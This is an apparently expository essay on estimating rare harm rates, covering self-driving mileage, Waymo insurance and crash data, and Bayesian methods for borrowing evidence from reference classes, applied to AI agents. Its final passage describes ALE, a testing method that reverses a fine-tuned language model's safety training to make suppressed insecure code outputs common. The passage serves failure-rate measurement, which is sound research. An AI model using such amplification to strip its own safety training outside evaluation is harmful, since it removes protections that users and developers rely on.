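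| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles (US drivers) | 1.6 million miles |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles (US drivers) | 3.9 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US drivers) | 275 million miles |
| 1 catastrophic failure per billion hours (civil aircraft) | 3 billion hours |

The rates for US drivers come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated that 100 self-driving cars, running day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, because the margin of error on a count of n is about 1.96/√n. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, they would drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths occurred, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

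Aviation has even stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

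A Bayesian prior helps little unless it is already very strong. Littlewood and Strigini show that, with a flat prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another T hours without failing. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million more failure-free hours therefore needs to have seen a million already. If only 1,000 hours of testing are feasible, the prior has to make up for the other 999,000, so the assessor would have to believe almost the whole claim before the test began.

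Extrapolating from a falling failure rate doesn't work either. Butler and Finelli examined a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach aviation's target, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years of testing. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. A developer who patches an AI agent after every incident should expect the same diminishing returns.

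Werling and colleagues at BMW offer a partial answer for self-driving cars. They call the attempt to prove safety by road mileage alone the "Approval Trap" and propose testing components separately, then calculating the failure rate of the whole system. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor missed no pedestrians, another missed one and the third missed two, which gives an estimated failure probability of 1.1 in 100,000 for the whole system. Testing the system as a unit would take about 100 times as many encounters to support the same figure.

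Nearly all of this reduction in testing comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. If they tended to miss the same pedestrians, say in fog, the system could have the same three miss rates and still fail 0.3% of the time, about 270 times the estimate. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson tested such an assumption by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that two components almost never fail together can take as much testing as the whole system would have needed.

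### Where the mileage stands

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million by the summer of 2026, although the claim about deaths also requires that none occurred in those miles. The 8.8 billion miles needed for a precise estimate are still decades away.

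Kalra and Paddock mainly concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. Waymo's mileage does not contradict this, because the company accumulated nearly all of it by carrying passengers. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, report that the industry largely resists proof by mileage because of its cost and risk. For some AI systems, exposure is much easier to accumulate. A service that handles 10 million tasks a day would complete the 750,000 tasks in the table in under two hours, but they would be useful as evidence only if somebody could tell which of them had caused harm.

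The 200 million miles also combine different versions of Waymo's software, and Jang notes that the mid-2023 version does not carry the same risk as the mid-2024 version. Anyone who adds up the miles of both is using the earlier version as a reference class for the later one. A strict assessor would restart the count with each release, so a developer that releases a new model every few months would never accumulate a long record.

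### Conservative Bayesian inference

A prior such as Gamma(4, 4) gives a probability to every possible rate, and few assessors could defend all of those probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify much less. In the version in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), she states how confident she is that the system meets an engineering goal, and the lowest rate that such a system could possibly have. Infinitely many priors fit these two beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

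Suppose an assessor wants to claim that an AI agent's harm rate is no higher than 4 per million tasks. Pre-release evidence makes her 80% confident that the rate is at most 0.5 per million, which was the developer's goal. The agent then completes 500,000 tasks without an incident.

1. The worst prior puts the 80% at exactly 0.5 per million, because a clean record is less likely at this rate than at any other that meets the goal. It puts the remaining 20% just above 4, because a clean record is likelier there than at any other rate that violates the claim.
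2. A clean record has probability e^(−0.5 × 0.5) = 0.78 at the lower rate and e^(−4 × 0.5) = 0.135 at the higher one.
3. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.78 = 0.623 and 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.027. The confidence in the claim is 0.623/(0.623 + 0.027), or 96%.

Any other prior that fits her two beliefs would give at least 96%. In general, if q is the prior confidence in a goal g and L is the limit to be shown, the failure-free exposure needed for 95% confidence is

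T = ln[19(1 − q)/q] / (L − g)

With the assessor's figures, this is 445,000 tasks, compared with 750,000 under the rule of three.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. The engineering goal is to be a hundred times safer. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

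Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on history, by asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be free of safety faults. Those systems are a reference class, so the method still depends on a judgement of similarity, although the assessor uses that judgement to support one probability instead of a whole distribution.

Conservative inference becomes extremely pessimistic once incidents occur. The earlier agent had 3 incidents in 2 million tasks. If the lowest possible rate is 0.01 per million, the worst prior now puts the 80% at that rate, where three incidents would be almost impossible, and the other 20% just above 4 per million. Confidence that the agent's rate is at most 4 per million falls to about 0.02%, compared with 95% under the Gamma(4, 4) prior.

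The truth is probably much closer to the second figure. The agent's raw rate is 1.5 per million, and the worst prior gives no probability to rates between 0.5 and 4. An assessor who considers such rates plausible can add that belief as a constraint, and the result will be less extreme. Without it, the answer depends heavily on the assumed lowest possible rate, which is hard to justify with data. In one of the driving examples, Zhao and colleagues find that a single death raises the required distance to 3.88 billion miles, assuming a lowest possible rate of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. Assuming 10⁻¹² instead would reduce it to about 2.2 billion.

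The method also lets an assessor avoid restarting the count with each release. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim for that version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. Even a small doubt about whether the two versions are alike can therefore add millions of miles of driving, so it is risky to assume that a model's predecessor is a suitable reference class.

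### Waymo's insurance claims

Waymo's liability claims are a good test of whether borrowing improves an estimate, because the company has a long record and a large comparison group. A study described in Waymo (2024) compared the company's claims over 25.3 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers from the reinsurer Swiss Re. Those benchmarks drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the benchmarks. Jang gives Waymo's underlying counts as nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims.

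Waymo's two injury claims put it 92% below the human benchmark, so about 2/0.08, or 25, claims would have been expected at the benchmark rate. Because the 92% is rounded, the expected count could be anywhere from about 24 to 27. The exact 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.22. Dividing by 25 gives a ratio between about 0.01 and 0.29, so even the upper limit is less than a third of the human rate. Waymo's own record is therefore enough to show that its rate of injury claims was below the benchmark, even with only two claims.

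If human drivers are the reference class, with the same Gamma(4, 4) prior as before, the posterior is Gamma(4 + 2, 4 + 25). Its mean is 6/29, or 0.21, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.40, so the estimated reduction falls from 92% to 79%. The credibility weight on Waymo's own record is 86%, but the prior still adds four imaginary claims to the two real ones.

Nothing about Waymo's driving justifies that change. The prior assumes the company's cars belong to a group of human drivers whose claim rates vary by about half their mean. If they did, a fleet with 25 expected claims would have two or fewer only 0.4% of the time. It is doubtful that software, which can't get drunk or tired, belongs in such a group, and two claims where 25 were expected are evidence against including it.

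### A yardstick or a prior

The original study compares Waymo's claim count with the count expected from human drivers' claims. Changing the human benchmark changes this comparison but not the estimate of Waymo's own rate. For example, the reduction in injury claims is 90% instead of 92% when the benchmark is newer cars with driver-assistance features. Waymo's rate is still two claims in 25.3 million miles, or 0.08 per million.

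A prior changes the estimated rate. With the Gamma(4, 4) prior, Waymo's estimated rate rises to about 0.20 claims per million miles, because human drivers have more claims. A benchmark used as a yardstick must count the same events under similar conditions, and using it as a prior also requires a reason to think that the system's rate is probably near it. Many comparisons between AI systems and people meet the first requirement more easily than the second. An AI agent that processes refunds can make the same errors as a human clerk, so the clerk's error rate is a sensible standard for the agent, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent will make those errors.

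Using the wrong prior is more dangerous when the record is bad. Suppose a new agent has 3 incidents in its first 125,000 tasks, when 0.5 would be expected at its class's rate. The raw ratio is 6, with an exact interval from 1.2 to 17.5, which suggests that the agent is worse than its class. The Gamma(4, 4) prior reduces the estimate to 1.6, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.9 that includes the class's rate. This reduction is a sensible allowance for bad luck if the agent belongs to the class, but if it has a new kind of fault, people relying on the reduced estimate would miss most of the warning in its record.

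### What refusing to borrow costs

Waymo's injury claims are an unusually favourable case for relying on the record alone, because 25 expected claims are enough to distinguish a large improvement from luck. At the US rate, only 0.28 deaths would be expected over the same 25.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on the ratio of Waymo's death rate to the human rate would be about 11, so the record could not rule out a rate ten times the human one. Most AI systems have too little data to rule out high rates of their most severe harms, and newly released systems have too little for nearly all harms.

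Suppose the operator of the hypothetical agent would expand its use if its harm rate were below 1 per million and withdraw it if the rate were above 4. The agent's exact interval of 0.31 to 4.38 supports neither decision. Waiting for more data means leaving the agent running, and that decision also implies some view of its harm rate.

Defenders of the strict position reply that a lack of evidence is a reason to depend on the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. If a design needs more reliability than that, designers have to add separate protection. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be requiring human approval for its most dangerous actions until it has a longer record. This is often better than trusting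 an uncertain estimate, but choosing which actions need approval requires some idea of how often they go wrong.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) left more room for outside evidence. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they stand by their basic message but deny having set a fixed limit on what an assessor can claim. They write that the limit depends partly on the evidence about the specific system and partly on "the state of general knowledge about that category of systems", which is a case for borrowing as much as that general knowledge supports.

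Insurers can't wait for a record. Jang notes that when a self-driving service first enters Miami, an insurer has to set a price before there are any local claims. The insurer could draw on Waymo's record in Phoenix, which comes from the same company but different roads, or on the record of Miami's human drivers, who use the same roads but are a different kind of driver.

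## The case for borrowing in proportion to similarity

An insurer pricing Waymo's service in Miami can count each Phoenix mile as a fraction of a Miami mile, instead of using the Phoenix record in full or ignoring it. The insurer can base that fraction on how similar the two cities are, or on how well the first Miami crashes fit the Phoenix rate.

Medical statisticians developed most of the methods for borrowing in proportion to similarity. A trial may have only a few dozen patients on the standard treatment, while earlier trials recorded hundreds. Adding the earlier patients makes the comparison more precise, but it biases the result if patients or medical care have changed since. The US Food and Drug Administration discusses this kind of borrowing in its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). According to *NP-LEAP* (Alt, Dewaskar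 and colleagues, 2026), the agency's preference in that draft is to discount the old data by an amount that depends on the new data, rather than by a fixed amount, because this performs better when the two conflict.

### Discounting the class's record

Ibrahim and Chen proposed the power prior in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the reference class's data to a power a, between 0 and 1:

posterior(λ) ∝ L(λ; system) × L(λ; class)^a × π(λ)

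L is the likelihood and π is a vague starting prior. The analyst pools the two records when a = 1 and ignores the class when a = 0. For a class with n₀ incidents in T₀ tasks, the Poisson likelihood is proportional to λ^(n₀) e^(−λT₀). Raising this to the power a gives λ^(an₀) e^(−aλT₀), which is the likelihood for an₀ incidents in aT₀ tasks. The estimated rate is therefore about (n + an₀)/(T + aT₀).

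Suppose the class's rate of 4 per million comes from 400 incidents in 100 million tasks. The hypothetical agent with 3 incidents in 2 million tasks then has the following estimates.

| Power a | Incidents borrowed | Estimated rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 400 | 4.0 |

Even after a 90% discount, the class still supplies 40 of the 43 incidents. A 99% discount reproduces the Gamma(4, 4) prior. When the reference class is large, the agent's own record has much influence only if a is very small. Alt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *hdbayes*, recommend trying several values of a to see how much the estimate changes, and here it changes by a factor of more than two.

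The normalized power prior treats a as unknown and estimates it along with the rate, usually starting from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. This lets the discount grow when the records disagree, but the method works less well when they agree. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves the claim in its title for normal and binomial data. Even if the two records match perfectly and both are unlimited in size, a Beta(p, q) prior on a only becomes Beta(p + ½, q). An analyst who starts with every value of a equally likely, for a mean of 0.5, ends with a mean of 0.6.

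The commensurate prior, which Hobbs and colleagues introduced about a decade after the power prior, gives the system and the class separate rates and limits how far apart they can be:

log λ(system) ~ Normal(log λ(class), 1/q)

The difference between the two logarithms is the log-deflator θ, so this amounts to a normal prior on θ with mean 0 and variance 1/q. At q = 4, θ has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the prior is similar to Gamma(4, 4). *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) puts a prior on q with a narrow peak at 200, for sources that are nearly identical, and a flat stretch from 0 to 3, for sources that are barely related. The 95% interval for the deflator is 0.87 to 1.15 at q = 200 and 0.14 to 7.1 at q = 1.

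Those defaults leave out a wide middle range. The 19 Canadian life insurers had ratios with a standard deviation of about 0.11, which corresponds to q of about 80. That value has almost no probability under the default prior. Chen and colleagues say that users should scrutinise the defaults for each problem. An AI developer has particular reason to do so, because the default would make two quite similar agents look either identical or unrelated.

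Both a and q describe how much data sets differ, and an analyst with one system and one reference class has only two data sets from which to estimate them. More incidents in each do not help much, just as measuring two people's heights very precisely reveals little about how much heights vary. Alt, Dewaskar and colleagues conclude that, with a single historical source, the prior on the amount of borrowing has to be strongly informative.

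### The robust mixture prior

A third approach mixes an informative prior with a vague one. For the deflator r, the prior could be

prior(r) = 0.8 × Gamma(4, 4) + 0.2 × Gamma(0.5, 0.5)

The first component is the class prior from before. The second also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is 1.4 instead of 0.5, and it counts for half an expected incident. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the components of such a prior as competing models, one that borrows from historical data and one that ignores it. The 80% is the analyst's confidence, before seeing the data, that the agent belongs with its class.

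The data then change that 80%. In the form that Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, give, the odds in favour of the class are multiplied by the probability of the observed count under the class component, divided by its probability under the vague one. For a Gamma(c, c) component, that probability is the negative binomial

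P(n) = [Γ(c + n)/(Γ(c) n!)] × [c/(c + E)]^c × [E/(c + E)]^n

where E is the expected count and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For the agent with 3 incidents against 8 expected, the calculation runs as follows.

1. With c = 4, the probability of exactly 3 incidents is 7.3%.
2. With c = 0.5, it is 6.3%.
3. The ratio is 1.16, so the odds rise from 4 to 4.63, and the weight on the class rises from 0.80 to 0.82.

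Three incidents are about as likely if the agent belongs to its class as if it does not, so observing them barely changes the analyst's confidence that it belongs. The estimated deflator is 0.55, compared with 0.58 under the class prior alone. Even if there had been 8 incidents, exactly the number expected, the weight would have risen only to 0.92.

Waymo's two injury claims, where the human benchmark implied 25, are a much harder test. The probability of two claims is 0.27% under the class component and 5.0% under the vague one. The odds in favor of the class component therefore fall from 4 to 0.21, and its weight falls from 0.80 to 0.18. The estimated reduction in claims is then 88%, much closer to the raw 92% than the 79% estimated with all the weight on the human-driver class. The table gives the same calculation for other records.

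| Incidents | Expected | Raw ratio | Weight on class | Estimate, class prior alone | Estimate, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.74 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.71 | 1.56 | 2.11 |

The mixture is good at detecting systems that are much safer than their class, but poor at detecting dangerous ones. If 8 incidents are expected and none are reported, the weight on the class falls to 0.17, but if 20 are reported it is still 0.74. Gamma(4, 4) gives very little probability to ratios near zero and much more to ratios above 2, so a clean record is more surprising than 20 incidents. This is the wrong way round for safety, because an agent's record may be clean only because nobody noticed its failures. The missing reports then count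 as evidence that the agent is unlike its class, and its estimated rate is two thirds lower than the class prior alone would give.

The last row is the new agent from the previous section, which had 3 incidents in its first 125,000 tasks. Its raw ratio of 6 was a warning sign, but the class prior reduced the estimate to 1.6. The mixture raises it only to 2.1, because three incidents are too few to show that the agent is different from the rest of its class.

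### Choosing the vague component

Making the second component even vaguer reduces the protection it gives the analyst. If she replaces Gamma(0.5, 0.5) with Gamma(0.001, 0.001), the weight on the class after Waymo's two claims is 0.96, higher than before the data came in. The very vague prior spreads its probability so thinly over extreme ratios that any particular count becomes improbable, including the one that occurred. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) describes the usual remedy, a vague component that carries as much information as a single observation.

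Ratta and colleagues argue that a very vague component can still work if the analyst chooses its spread and weight together. They show that, for normal priors, many pairs of weight and spread lead to practically the same conclusions. With Gamma(0.001, 0.001), the analyst would have to give the class a starting weight of about 4% instead of 80% to finish with the same 0.18. So a statement such as "we are 80% confident that this agent resembles its class" has no definite consequence until the analyst also says what the agent would be like if it did not.

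### What a single discount leaves out

Borrowing from a class with a different rate biases the estimate. Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, show that many of these methods compute a weighted average of the two records, with a bias equal to the weight on the outside data times the true difference between their rates. Under the Gamma(4, 4) prior, the class has a weight of one third in the hypothetical agent's estimate. If the agent's true rate were 1 per million and the class's were 4, the estimate would be too high by an average of 1 per million, a third of the difference, and so would average twice the agent's true rate.

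Regulators want to limit how often a trial declares a useless drug effective. Kimura and Tamano point out that if this guarantee has to hold however different the old data are, the old data must get zero weight. They therefore ask the analyst to state the largest difference she considers possible, and then subtract the worst bias it could cause. Stating that difference is still a judgement about similarity, but an AI developer might find it easier than choosing a value of a, because others can use evidence to dispute a claim such as "at most 2 per million apart".

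The power prior would also apply the same discount, a, whatever the reason for the mismatch. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (Huang, Lee and He, 2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the two groups have different members, from outcome drift, in which similar members have different results. A developer can use a table of reference rates by type of task to correct for covariate shift, such as an agent changing files more often than its class, but not for outcome drift, such as an agent damaging more files per change.

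Huang and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated pairs of studies with each kind of mismatch. In the harder cases of outcome drift, its bias was up to five times smaller than the best standard method's. The network is reliable only for mismatches like those in its training simulations, so whoever designs the simulations still has to anticipate how the groups could differ.

Chen and colleagues describe a way to discount individual members of a reference class instead of the whole class. The latent exchangeability prior treats the old data as a mixture of patients who resemble the current ones and patients who don't, and estimates which group each patient belongs to. For AI, the members could be individual agents. But in one simulation that they cite, the method's benefit disappeared when the number of relevant patients stayed the same and the number of irrelevant ones grew. Adding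 every available agent to a reference class can therefore make it less useful, even with a method designed to pick out the relevant ones. Chen and colleagues suggest first selecting the outside cases that match the current ones on known characteristics, then discounting those.

### Waymo's crashes in four cities

Jang measures similarity directly, using 648 crashes over an estimated 116 million miles that Waymo reported to the US road safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026. The regulator requires reports regardless of who was at fault, so these crashes are far more frequent than the insurance claims in the previous section.

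Let j be a city, v a software version and t a quarter. The model is

n(j, v, t) ~ Poisson(λ(j, v, t) × T(j, v, t))

log λ(j, v, t) = β₀ + β·x + α(j) + γ(v) + δ(j, v)

Here n is the number of crashes and T the number of miles. The intercept β₀ sets the overall level, and x holds six measured conditions, such as the density of intersections and the share of driving at night. The city effect α captures everything else that makes a city more or less dangerous, γ is the effect of the software version, and δ allows that effect to differ between cities.

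In the simpler form of the model, the cities are exchangeable, so each α is an independent draw from Normal(0, τ²). In the other form, similar cities have similar effects. The α's then follow a Gaussian process with covariance σ² S(j, j′), where

S(j, j′) = exp(−d(j, j′)² / 2ℓ²)

This is the same kernel as in the pension model, but d is the distance between descriptions of two cities instead of a difference in age. Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 hexagons and collected data on each hexagon's roads, population, land use and past crashes. Jang then trained a small neural network to convert each hexagon into 32 numbers, so that hexagons where human drivers had similar claim rates would get similar numbers, and averaged these over each city to describe it. The similarity between San Francisco and Boston is 0.87, and between Los Angeles and Phoenix it is 0.53.

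Before fitting the full model, Jang calculated ordinary Bühlmann–Straub credibility weights for the four cities.

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate per million | Credibility weight | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

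These weights are surprisingly low for cities with so many crashes. They imply that a city needs about 56 million miles, or some 310 crashes at the overall rate of 5.59 per million, before its own record counts for half of its estimate. Jang derives a second weight that gives a very different impression. It applies to the logarithm of the rate, in a model with only an intercept and a city effect:

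estimated α = Z × (log(own rate) − β₀), where Z = Nτ²/(Nτ² + 1)

N is the number of crashes. Setting τ to the fitted standard deviation of the city effects, about 0.38, gives weights of 0.91 for Austin and 0.97 for San Francisco. The log-scale formula assumes that crashes within a city vary only as much as a Poisson model allows. For the lower weights, Jang measured the variation between quarters and software versions within each city, which was much larger than that. Austin's 74 crashes therefore count for 12% or 91% of its estimate, depending on how the analyst explains the extra variation.

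The log-scale weight has another drawback when incidents are rare. It equals N/(N + 1/τ²), which is the earlier credibility formula with the observed count in place of the expected one. With τ = 0.5, the hypothetical agent's 3 incidents get a weight of 0.43 instead of two thirds. With no incidents, the weight is zero and the logarithm of the agent's own rate is minus infinity, so the formula gives no answer. The underlying model still gives a most probable rate, which is 1.7 per million for an agent with no incidents in 2 million tasks. A developer should therefore fit the model itself instead of using the formula.

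### Whether similar cities had similar crash rates

To compare the models, Jang left out one city at a time, fitted each model to the other three, and scored its prediction for the missing city. The scores are log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Total score over four cities |
|---|---|
| One rate for all cities | −133.2 |
| Exchangeable cities | −28.2 |
| Similarity by human crash rate | −29.6 |
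| Similarity by raw features | −30.2 |
| Learned similarity | −30.2 |

The model that treated all cities as identical predicted badly, mostly because of Phoenix. The other three cities' combined rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles would imply about 345 crashes in Phoenix, which had 134. Jang says partial pooling outperformed "no pooling", but the losing model pooled the cities completely. None of the models relied on a city's own record alone, which would be impossible for a city with no record, so the comparison does not test the strict position described in the previous section.

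Measured similarity did not improve the predictions. The exchangeable model gave the observed crashes about seven times the probability that the learned kernel did. Jang notes that the order of the four models other than the single pool changes from one run of the fitting program to the next, so this result doesn't clearly favor either model. But Phoenix had the lowest crash rate of the four cities and Austin the highest, even though their similarity of 0.91 is the highest that Jang reports. Austin was also the city where the learned kernel did worst relative to the exchangeable model, as one would expect if it borrowed from Phoenix.

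The mileage figures may explain part of the gap between those two cities. Jang estimated each city's miles from its share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025. Austin's public service began only in 2025, so its share of recent driving was probably larger than its share of the total. The method would then overstate Austin's crash rate and understate the rate in Phoenix, where Waymo has operated for much longer.

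Jang ran simulations to find out whether data from four cities was enough to detect an advantage. The simulations assumed that city effects follow the learned similarities. With 648 crashes, the learned kernel typically beat the exchangeable model by 1.65 units, but in about a quarter of the runs it had no advantage. Adding crashes in the same four cities hardly helped, because the main source of noise was which four cities happened to be in the data. With 40 crashes per city, about twelve cities were needed for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over the kernel based on raw features.

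Twelve cities with 40 crashes each have only 480 crashes between them, fewer than the four real cities had. A dozen AI agents with modest records would therefore be more useful than four with long ones for testing a measure of similarity between agents. Twelve is a best case, since it assumes that the measure is exactly right. A partly right measure would have a smaller advantage, which would be harder to detect.

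### Why the predictions for new cities are too low

The model is meant to estimate crash rates in cities without a record, and Jang applies it to Miami, Boston and Denver. The table also shows how each median would change after a hypothetical first million miles with 0, 1 or 3 crashes.

| City | Predicted median per million miles | 95% interval | After 0 crashes | After 1 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
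| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.13 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 2.19 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.76 |

The updates move in the right direction, and they are largest for Miami, which has the widest interval. But the starting points are implausibly low. The four existing cities had between 2.9 and 10.2 crashes per million miles, and there is no apparent reason for Waymo's cars to crash several times less often in Miami, Boston or Denver. Denver's interval excludes both the overall rate of 5.59 and the rate in Austin, the city most similar to Denver in the model.

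The software version explains most of the discrepancy. Jang's formula for a new city is

λ(new) = exp(β₀ + β·x + α(new))

and it leaves out γ, the version effect. About 99% of the crashes involved one version, whose estimated effect is 1.81, and e^1.81 is about 6.1. The predictions therefore describe a car with software of average effect, which is not the software that Waymo would send to Miami. Multiplying the medians by 6.1 gives about 4.2 for Miami, 7.2 for Boston and 6.0 for Denver, all within the range of the existing cities.

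Because of this omission, an insurer using the published medians would set its premium far too low and then mistake an ordinary first year for a bad one. Jang presents three crashes in the first million miles as an adverse outcome, but at the overall rate of the existing cities, the expected number is 5.6, and three or fewer would occur only 19% of the time.

The version effect itself is doubtful. The estimates imply that the main version crashed 14 to 16 times as often per mile as the two rarer ones. Since the main version had 99% of the crashes, this would require the rarer versions to have driven roughly 13% of the miles. Waymo publishes mileage by city, not by version, and Jang does not explain how the miles were allocated among versions. If each version was assigned an equal share, for instance, the main one would look dangerous simply because it did most of the driving. The allocation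 also affects the variation within cities, so it may explain why the credibility weights are so low (0.12 to 0.46).

Similarity has very little effect on these predictions. The city effect that Boston would borrow from San Francisco is estimated at −0.02, a reduction of 2%, and none of the four city effects exceeds 10% in either direction. The six measured conditions account for most of the differences between cities, but four cities are too few to estimate their six coefficients, and these are nearly as uncertain after fitting as they were in the prior.

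The widths of the intervals support the same conclusion. Denver has the narrowest interval of the three new cities, even though it is the least similar to its nearest neighbour, and that neighbour, Austin, has the fewest miles. This conflicts with Jang's explanation that the widths depend on how similar each new city is to its nearest neighbour and how much data that neighbour has. With a standard deviation of 0.38, the city effect can account for a factor of about two in either direction. Miami's interval extends by a factor of about 16, so most of its width comes from the intercept and the six coefficients.

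A developer adapting this approach to AI agents could avoid the version problem by recording each release's exposure separately and including the current release's effect in every prediction. Similarity between agents is harder to measure. Jang could train a similarity measure for cities because human drivers have crashed often enough in all of them to show which streets are alike. Agents have no such shared record of serious incidents, so a developer would have to learn their similarity from more plentiful data, such as minor errors or test failures.

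## The case for measuring failures by testing

Developers can produce failures in tests without waiting for an agent to harm anyone. Those who favour testing object to relying on incident records because serious incidents are few and come late. By the time an agent has had 3 incidents, its developer may have replaced the version that caused them, so the record would be only indirect evidence about the current version. Running the current version on a million simulated tasks gives direct evidence if the simulation is realistic.

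### Simulated deployments instead of actuarial tables

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose that insurers price AI agents by testing them. An insurer's expected loss is the cost of a typical failure, times the probability of failure per unit of use, times the amount of use. Actuaries would normally take the probability from a table of past claims. But the length of the tasks that coding agents can complete doubles about every four months, so within a year an agent could be doing tasks eight times as long, and the old claims would come from a much less capable product. Until claims tables mature, Trout and colleagues would simulate each customer's deployment and count the failures. This gives a probability for each kind of failure, as an actuarial table does.

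Simulation can also distinguish between customers who use the same model. Two customer-service agents may fail at very different rates because one has better safeguards, but an industry-wide table would give both the same average. Trout and colleagues use adversarial tests, in which testers try to break the system, to find out how costly a failure could be rather than how often failures happen. An insurer that used the success rate of these attacks as a claim frequency would overstate most customers' risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which tests AI systems and arranges insurance for them, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal.

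Measuring a failure rate by simple counting takes many runs when failures are rare. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation for cars. If an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, seeing that many failures takes about 9.6 million runs, and a person or program has to judge every one.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reduces the testing needed by making the failure common, measuring its rate under those conditions and calculating the original rate from the result. The main example is Qwen3-8B, a small open model that the researchers fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time such a test takes can reveal part of the secret. Two thousand runs typically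 contain no failures, which by the rule of three shows only that the rate is below about 0.15%.

**Amplify.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Let p_M be the distribution before the safety training and p_N the one after it. For each possible token u, the method defines a family of artificial models:

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α[log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z

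Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the safety-trained model and α = 0 gives the original. Positive values make outputs that the training suppressed more likely than they were in the original. If an insecure token had a probability of 1% before the training and 0.1% after it, its probability at α = 2 is about 51%.

The next step, **Locate**, is to choose α. It has to be high enough to produce plenty of failures, but not so high that nearly every run fails, because the failure rate then levels off and no longer shows how it behaves at lower values of α. Reichherzer and colleagues generate 128 runs at each of 13 to 23 settings and measure how far the outputs move from the original model's. The measure uses only token probabilities, so nobody has to judge these runs. A formula converts it into a rough proxy for the failure rate, and the method picks the highest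 α at which the logarithm of that proxy is still rising in a straight line. In the example, this is α = 4.5.

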